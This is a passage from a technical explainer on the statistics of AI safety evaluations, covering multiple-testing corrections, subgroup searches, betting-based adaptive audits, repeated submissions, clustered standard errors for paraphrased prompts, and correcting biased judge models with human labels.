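This is an ordinary fixed split, except that the subgroup is not yet defined when the trial begins. The subgroup test is valid because, as with an independent pilot, its patients were not used to build the rule.

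Searching for a subgroup uses up a lot of data. In the running example, suppose the evaluator searches half of the 2,000 prompts and correctly identifies the subgroup with a 13% rate, which leaves only 200 of that subgroup's 400 prompts for the test. At a 1% level, the test has 18% power, compared with 37% for an evaluator who named the subgroup in advance and could use all 400. An evaluator who already suspects a particular language should therefore name it in advance.

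*Chiseling* (2025) describes a way to keep more of the data for the test. The analyst starts with the whole population and repeatedly removes parts of it, seeing results only for the cases already removed and using them to choose the next cut. The results for the cases still in the candidate subgroup haven't influenced its boundary, so they can serve as a fresh sample.

In the best case, this would leave all 400 of the subgroup's prompts for the test. But the first cut has to come from earlier knowledge or a small separate sample. If the analyst tests several candidate subgroups, those tests have to share the false-positive budget.

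*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) calculates bounds on a model's performance that hold for all the subgroups in a large collection at once. The auditor can look at every result and then report any subgroup, because the bounds already allow for the search. A bootstrap determines how wide the bounds must be. In simplified form, it resamples the data many times, records the largest error across all the subgroups each time, and sets the bounds wide enough to cover that largest error in 95% of the samples.

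This makes the test stricter for every subgroup. With the 20 separate topics, an alarm would need a measured rate of 18.4% instead of 14.9%, or about 2.80 standard errors above the limit instead of 1.64. Overlapping subgroups raise the threshold less than the same number of separate ones. The collection of subgroups can be very large, but the auditor still has to fix it in advance.

An evaluator who doesn't know which subgroup to look for can't oversample it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example with a 5% limit on failures, where certifying one acceptable subgroup takes 312 cases. If the subgroup accounts for 1% of use, an evaluator who draws cases from general use needs about 31,200 to get that many from the subgroup.

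An overall audit can't replace a test of that subgroup. A model that fails 15% of the time there and 2% of the time elsewhere still has an 85% chance of passing a 400-case audit.

Some kinds of harm may be unknown before testing starts. The evaluator can then register a method for finding them instead of a list. For example, the plan could have reviewers sort the harmful responses from the first third of the prompts into at most five types, then test for each type in the rest of the data at the 0.2% level. This uses 1 percentage point of the 5% budget and leaves 4 for the overall test. The reviewers can define the types however they like, but they can't add a sixth after seeing the test data.

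### Auditing without a fixed plan

Many audits have no separate search stage. The auditor sends a few prompts, looks at the responses, tries something more promising, and stops when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary p-value is not valid for this, because an auditor who recalculates it after every response and can continue indefinitely will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the p-value with the money an auditor holds after a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that the model is worse than the limit allows. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor's money is then an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

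Suppose the limit is 10% and the auditor bets on a rate of 20%. Each harmful response multiplies the auditor's money by 0.20/0.10, or 2. Each harmless response multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 1

so the bet is fair. Five harmful responses in a row would turn $1 into $32.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis on reaching $20, which is $1 divided by the 5% budget. This keeps the false-positive risk within 5%. If the null hypothesis were true and an auditor who always stops at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, the auditor would end with more than 0.05 × $20, or $1, on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor decides to stop.

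The auditor can also choose a different subgroup for each bet, without listing the subgroups in advance, because no bet favors the auditor if every subgroup is within the limit. But after choosing a subgroup, the auditor must draw the next prompt from it at random. Handpicking a prompt that seems likely to cause harm would break the guarantee.

This flexibility has little downside when a breach is large. If the true rate is 30%, the bet on 20% typically reaches $20 after about 24 prompts. The downside is greater for a small breach, because the same bet tends to lose money if the true rate is 13%. Betting on exactly 13% works, but it typically takes about 650 prompts to reach $20. An ordinary test with its sample size fixed in advance at 650 prompts would have about 82% power.

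Zhou and colleagues test two null hypotheses at the same time:

- The model's null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets the target. Rejecting it means that the model fails in at least one subgroup, although the test doesn't establish which.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, after at most a set number of cases, the auditor's strategy will keep choosing subgroups in which the model fails. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this auditor's search.

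Both tests can use the full 5% because the two hypotheses can't both be true. If the model meets the target in every subgroup, the auditor can't keep finding failures. The test of the auditor's hypothesis can't usefully start until the set number of cases is complete, because the auditor might still find a failure before then.

Both hypotheses can be false, however. A model may have a serious weakness that the auditor's strategy never finds, and so pass the audit. Statistically, this isn't a false positive, because the claim is only about this auditor's search. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough cases, passing implies that the model meets the target everywhere, but only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failing subgroup eventually.

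Their experiments show that this matters. They simulated a system that answers difficult science questions and made it worse at chemistry. Some auditors followed fixed plans, such as sampling equally from all subjects. Another auditor retrained a prediction model after every result and then sampled mostly questions it predicted the system would get wrong.

The adaptive auditor found the weakness much more often than the fixed plans, which often passed the flawed system. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start needed only about 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

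The most successful betting method adjusted its bets to the failure rates observed so far. It also divided its starting money among bets that began at different times, so that losses made while the auditor was still learning didn't use up all the money.

An evaluator could divide the money between overall and subgroup claims in the same way. If each claim starts with 50 cents, the evaluator can reject its null hypothesis when that money grows to $20, a 40-fold gain that corresponds to a significance level of 2.5%.

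The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above their 83% target, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were, and the same betting method again had the most power among the adaptive methods. All these auditors were computer programs. No one has tested whether human auditors would follow the rules closely enough, especially the rule about random draws.

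### Repeating the evaluation until it passes

A developer whose model fails an audit can change something and submit it again. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the 5% limit, and each audit tests 400 new cases at a 5% significance level. The system passes if it has at most 12 failures, which happens about 3.6% of the time, rather than 5%, because failures come in whole numbers. Over 24 attempts at that failure rate, the chance of at least one false certificate is 58%.

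deVadoss simulated 24 successive submissions under three rules for the error budget. Each submission had a 70% chance of being an acceptable system, with a 2% failure rate. Otherwise it was exactly at the 5% limit, which counts as unacceptable. The table gives averages over 5,000 simulated sequences.

| Rule for the error budget | Acceptable systems certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate |
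|---|---|---|
| Halve the level at each submission | 21% | 1% |
| Reset it to 5% each time | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

deVadoss added this scenario after the first run. In the scenario planned originally, the unacceptable systems failed 8% of the time, and 400 cases were enough to catch almost all of them under every rule. Halving still certified only 21% of the acceptable systems. Every figure comes from simulation, with no real AI systems involved.

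Halving gives the first submission a level of 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. The levels never add up to more than 5%, so the guarantee holds for any number of submissions. But the later tests become almost impossible to pass. By the fifteenth submission, a system can have at most two failures in 400 cases to pass, while an acceptable system averages eight.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, lets the budget grow after a success. The developer has a balance, W, and can run the next test at any level α up to W/(1 + W). The balance falls by α/(1 − α) if the system fails the test and rises by up to 5 percentage points if it passes. Successful developers can therefore keep testing, but repeated failures use up the balance.

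This controls the marginal false discovery rate, defined here as

expected false certificates / (expected certificates + 0.95)

which stays at or below 5%. It doesn't control the chance of at least one false certificate. In the simulation, the marginal false discovery rate was only 2.7%, because each sequence produced about 16 certificates on average and fewer than half a false one. Yet a third of the sequences included a false certificate.

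Resetting the level did better than alpha-investing in this simulation. It certified slightly more of the acceptable systems, produced fewer false certificates, and had a lower marginal false discovery rate, at 1.6%. One reason is that alpha-investing can use very lenient levels after a run of successes. With a balance of 0.5, the next test can have a level as high as 33%. A developer could build up its balance with several clearly safe systems and then use it to test a doubtful one.

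The advantage of alpha-investing appears when every submission is unacceptable. All certificates are then false. If V is the expected number of them, the guarantee becomes

V / (V + 0.95) ≤ 0.05

which gives V ≤ 0.05. The chance of even one false certificate is therefore at most 5%, compared with up to 58% if the level resets. This is weak control again. Alpha-investing protects the public from a developer that keeps submitting bad systems, but not from one that submits a bad system among many good ones.

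If the evaluator can limit the number of submissions in advance, an equal split is much better than halving. With 24 tests, each gets about 0.21%, which allows up to eight failures in 400 cases. An acceptable system passes about 59% of the time, and the chance of any false certificate is still at most 5%. Doubling each audit to 800 cases raises the pass rate to more than 90%. The developer could pay for the extra cases, since it benefits from the repeated attempts.

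Whether submissions should share a budget depends on what has changed between them. Claims about two quite different products with different users are separate, and it is reasonable to test each at 5%. But if a developer resubmits the same system, or one with trivial changes, it is making the same claim again and should not get a new budget.

If the system hasn't changed, the evaluator can also use the betting method to avoid starting again. The bets would now be against the hypothesis that the system breaches the limit, and the money from one audit would carry over to the next. The chance of a false certificate stays within 5% however often the developer pays for more cases. The money can't carry over once the system changes, because the old results are about a different system.

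A developer could still try to get a new budget by splitting one product into several and submitting each separately. deVadoss proposes giving each firm a single budget to divide among its products as it chooses. The firm would have to fix the division before testing, and the regulator would have to know which products belong to the same firm.

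## What happens when results are not independent?

The tests in an evaluation can be related, as when an overall test and a subgroup test share prompts. This affects only how strictly the evaluator has to divide the error budget. If the test cases are related, as when ten prompts are paraphrases of one another, the p-values themselves are wrong, and changing how the budget is divided does not correct them.

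### Which rules allow for related tests?

Bonferroni splits and Holm's procedure are valid no matter how the tests are related. Three other rules require the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, which roughly means the tests tend to reject together.

The Šidák correction assumes independence, but an evaluator who uses it when the results are not independent risks very little. With a 5% false-positive budget, it sets the threshold for each of two tests at 2.53%, so the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum, 5.06%. For any number of tests, the sum stays below 5.13%.

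Hochberg's procedure uses the same levels as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. With two tests, it rejects both null hypotheses if both p-values are at most 5%, and otherwise rejects the one with the smaller p-value if that is at most 2.5%. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, it rejects both, while Holm's procedure rejects neither. To see what this can cost, suppose both null hypotheses are true and three things each happen 2.5% of the time:

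- Both p-values fall between 2.5% and 5%.
- The first p-value is below 2.5% and the second is above 5%.
- The second p-value is below 2.5% and the first is above 5%.

Each test on its own has the right error rate, but Hochberg's procedure gives a false positive 7.5% of the time.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when results are dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that under arbitrary dependence, the bound on this rate must be multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests. A 5% target then guarantees a rate of at most about 12% for six tests and 22% for fifty. The dependence patterns that would push the rate this high are unlikely in a safety evaluation. One-sided tests on overlapping groups usually have the positive dependence needed for the original bound to hold, because the shared prompts push their results in the same direction.

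Test results can be dependent even if the tests share no cases. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, study clinical trials with separate patient subgroups. If the analyst fits one model to all the treatment data and uses it in every subgroup's test, the p-values can become dependent, which breaks the usual assumptions of Benjamini-Hochberg. Zhang and Gao avoid this by fitting the model to some patients' treatment assignments and keeping the rest for the tests. Someone evaluating an AI system could create the same problem by estimating a judge model's error rate from one pool of human labels and using that estimate to correct the results in every language.

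When test results are positively dependent, an uncorrected analysis is usually less likely to produce at least one false positive than it would be if they were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair at the 5% level. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the rate was 4.2%.

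### Learning the dependence from the data

For one subgroup inside the whole sample, the evaluator can calculate the correlation exactly. With dozens of overlapping subgroups or unequal variances, resampling is an easier way to estimate the dependence. The max-t method uses the same kind of bootstrap as Cherian and Candès's fairness audits. It redraws the 2,000 prompts with replacement several thousand times, and each prompt keeps its score and all its subgroup memberships. For each redraw, it calculates how far each group's new rate is above its original rate, measured in standard errors, and records the largest value. The critical value for every test is the number that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

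If the groups are almost identical, the critical value is close to the 1.64 of a single test. In the running example it is about 1.92, compared with 1.96 for an equal split. The Romano-Wolf procedure, published in 2005, extends this method as Holm's procedure extends Bonferroni, by recalculating the critical value for the remaining tests after each rejection. With the expected counts, the subgroup's z-score of 2.00 exceeds 1.92, so the subgroup test raises an alarm. The critical value for the overall test then falls to 1.64, and its z-score of 1.79 is high enough to raise a second alarm.

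Resampling needs enough data to be reliable. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested the main corrections while developing evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3 to 20 models in pairs on the same items. The next table gives the results for pass-or-fail scores. The error rates are for simulations in which all models are equally good. Power is the chance of showing that the best model differs from every other model, averaged over all sample sizes.

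| Correction | Error, 15 items | 30 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| max-t | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 21.9% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 22.8% |

Romano-Wolf uses almost all of the 5% false-positive budget in large samples, but it gains only about one percentage point of power over Holm's procedure. Shaffer's refinement of Holm gains as much without resampling. On small samples of real benchmark results, Shaffer had slightly more power than Romano-Wolf (15.1% against 14.3%), and with only ten items Romano-Wolf's error rate rose to 7.8%. The simulations measured errors only when no model differed from any other, so they check weak control but not strong control, which still rests on the mathematical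 proofs.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for samples of 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples or whenever a group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. A safety evaluation can easily have that few, since a model with a 1% harmful-response rate averages only four harmful responses in 400 prompts. But Shaffer's advantage comes from logical links between pairwise comparisons. For example, if models A and B are equally good, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. Tests of separate languages against a fixed limit mostly lack such links, so an evaluator with little data is better off using Holm's procedure for them.

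*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied the Romano-Wolf correction to 158 overlapping, prespecified subgroups of intensive-care patients. It compared two models that predict deaths in hospital and looked for subgroups in which one model ranked patients by risk much better than the other. A subgroup counted as high priority only if this gap and an index combining it with the death rate both passed their tests. The study shows that the method is practical at this scale, but it can't show a gain in power because no subgroup qualified with or without the correction.

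Nine subgroups had a gap statistically distinguishable from a minimum set in advance. Eight of them were groups of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, such as men or people over 80. These eight results are closer to one finding than to eight, because the same patients appear in several of the groups.

The preprint's simulations also show a problem that Romano-Wolf can't solve, because a correction for multiple tests depends on the accuracy of the individual tests. In subgroups of 25 patients with no true gap, the procedure reported one 60.6% of the time, while large-sample theory predicted 29.2%.

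### Paraphrases and repeated answers

Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the running example consist of ten paraphrases of each of 200 seed prompts, and all the paraphrases of a seed are in the same language. If one paraphrase gets a harmful response, the other nine are more likely to get one too. The 2,000 results then contain less information than results from 2,000 unrelated prompts would.

Let m be the number of prompts per seed, σ² the variance of one score, and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same seed. The total for one seed has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

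mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. The true variance is this many times the one the ordinary formula gives. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,000 prompts give an estimate about as precise as 714 independent ones would.

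The true standard error is √2.8, or 1.67, times the one the evaluator calculates. A test at a nominal 5% level rejects when the calculated z-score is above 1.64, which is really only 0.98 standard errors above the limit. A model exactly at the limit exceeds that about 16% of the time. Smaller shares of the budget are further off in relative terms:

| Plan for a 5% budget | Nominal level of each test | Actual level | Chance of at least one false positive |
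|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Overall and subgroup, equal split | 2.5% | 12% | 20% |
| Six separate languages, equal split | 0.83% | 7.6% | 38% |

The Bonferroni correction in the last row does not hold the risk to 5%. Its proof assumes that a test at 0.83% gives a false positive at most 0.83% of the time, which is not true here.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The correlation between two answers to the same question is then one third. An evaluator who collects ten answers per question and treats them as independent understates the variance of the average score by a factor of four, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 21% of the time. The evaluator should instead average the answers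 to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. In Miller's example, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions is also random.

Adding paraphrases similarly increases the effective sample size only up to a limit, which writing more seeds avoids. With 200 seeds and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same seed, a hundred paraphrases per seed give 20,000 results, which carry as much information as about 960 independent prompts, and adding more paraphrases can never raise that number above 1,000.

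Translation leads to both kinds of dependence. If an evaluator translates 400 prompts into six languages, each language's test contains every prompt once, so its p-value is valid. The overall test contains each prompt six times, so it needs a larger standard error. The six language tests are also related, since a difficult prompt is likely to be difficult in all of them. Holm's procedure remains valid without any change despite this dependence.

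### Standard errors for clustered prompts

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors for data of this kind, and Miller brought them to language-model evaluations. The formula adds a term to the ordinary variance of the average score:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of prompts, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts i and j from the same cluster. If scores from the same seed tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ in advance.

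Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The last column below shows the error rate each ratio implies for a nominal 5% one-sided test that ignores the clusters.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Actual level of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 7% |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 19% |
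| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 29% |

The ratio for MGSM implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 0.2 assumed for paraphrases is not extreme. But these benchmarks measure ability, and harmful responses may cluster more or less than wrong answers do.

Using the right standard error reverses both verdicts in the running example. With a design effect of 2.8, the overall rate of 11.2% is only 1.07 standard errors above the limit, and the subgroup rate of 13% is 1.20 above. The p-values rise from 0.037 to 0.14 for the overall test and from 0.023 to 0.12 for the subgroup test, so neither result is significant, even if each test uses the full 5%. Power at that level falls from 56% to 28% for the overall test and from 64% to 33% for the subgroup test. To restore it with the same kind of prompts, the evaluator would need 560 seeds instead of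 200.

In later work, Mandujano Reyes prefers a mixed-effects model to Miller's formula. The mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation comes from clusters and how much from single questions, and it can compare many AI models at once. However, it assumes that questions are equally correlated in every cluster, whereas Miller's formula lets the correlation vary. It can also fail without warning on pass-or-fail scores. In a first version of the simulations, it sometimes estimated no clustering in data that was weakly clustered.

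An evaluator can also resample whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Each round draws 200 seeds with replacement and includes all ten results for each seed drawn. Using these draws in the max-t method accounts for related prompts and related tests in one procedure.

All these remedies depend on the number of clusters, which can be small in a subgroup. The 400 subgroup prompts, for example, come from only 40 seeds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that nominal 5% tests have false-positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal approximations for small evaluations with clustered questions and favours a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. Arawjo found that most bootstrap confidence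 intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, so resampling the 40 seeds is unlikely to be reliable either.

### One judge for every response

When a single judge model scores every response, mistakes that are unrelated across responses and equally common in both directions only add noise. But the judge may also make the same kind of mistake throughout one subgroup, for example by scoring blunt phrasing in one language as hostile, which shifts that subgroup's measured rate. A clustered standard error can't reveal this shift, because the scores still vary around their shifted average in the usual way.

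Suppose the model's true rate in a language is exactly 10%, and the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. It will report a rate of

10% + 0.03 × 90% = 12.7%

Now suppose the true rate is 13%, and the judge never flags a harmless response but catches only 60% of the harmful ones. It will flag 7.8% of responses. The table shows how often each judge produces a false verdict at the 5% level.

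| Prompts in the language | False alarm (true rate 10%, reported 12.7%) | False certificate (true rate 13%, reported 7.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 57% | 45% |
| 1,600 | 96% | 93% |
| 6,400 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Collecting more data makes a false finding caused by the judge's bias look better supported. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias becomes twice as large relative to the standard error. As more prompts are added, the p-value shrinks towards zero.

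Dividing the budget offers little protection against a judge bias shared by all subgroups. Suppose that a 5% budget is split equally among six languages, each with 400 prompts and a true rate of harmful responses exactly at the 10% safety limit. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses in every language, the tests still give at least one false alarm almost 90% of the time. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out when an evaluator compares models or languages with one another, but not when the evaluator compares them with a fixed safety limit.

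A real example from Arawjo shows how convincing such a finding can look. Six judge models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and the analysis used their average scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with trained human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.6 substantial. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairwise differences remained significant after Holm's correction. But human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

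High agreement between a judge and people does little to prevent false positives, because the judge can still have a small, consistent bias. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error agrees with people most of the time, but the low error also makes its steady bias easier for a statistical test to detect. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false positives about 37% of the time.

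### Human checks by subgroup

The remedy is to have people score a random sample of responses in each subgroup and use the differences to correct the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this and includes the uncertainty of the correction in the standard error. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all prompts + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled prompts)

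Suppose people label 100 of the 400 responses in the language where the judge reports 12.7% instead of 10%. On average, the correction removes the whole bias. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if people had scored all 400 responses. Using only the 100 labels would give a standard error of 3.0, so the judge's scores are still useful despite their bias.

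In the essay example, this kind of correction gave a p-value of 0.31 with 30 labels per topic. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labels, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them.

This works only if the labelled responses are a random sample. If people label only the suspicious ones, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on unusual cases. The evaluator also can't reuse the responses it used to tune the judge, because the judge will be more accurate on those than on the rest.

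Each subgroup needs a large enough sample of labels. If an evaluator spreads 100 labels across all 2,000 prompts, only about 20 fall in the subgroup. If the judge is wrong on 2.7% of responses there, those 20 labels would show no mistakes about 58% of the time, and the standard correction would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but even 30 would show no mistakes 44% of the time. With 100 labels in the subgroup, this falls to about 6%.

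When the judge and the labels agree on every case in a sample, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to each condition's labels, one in which the judge wrongly flags a harmless response and one in which it misses a harmful one. The invented cases leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the margin of error. With 30 labels, the wider margin makes a certificate for a small subgroup much harder to earn, so the developer has a reason to pay for more labels.
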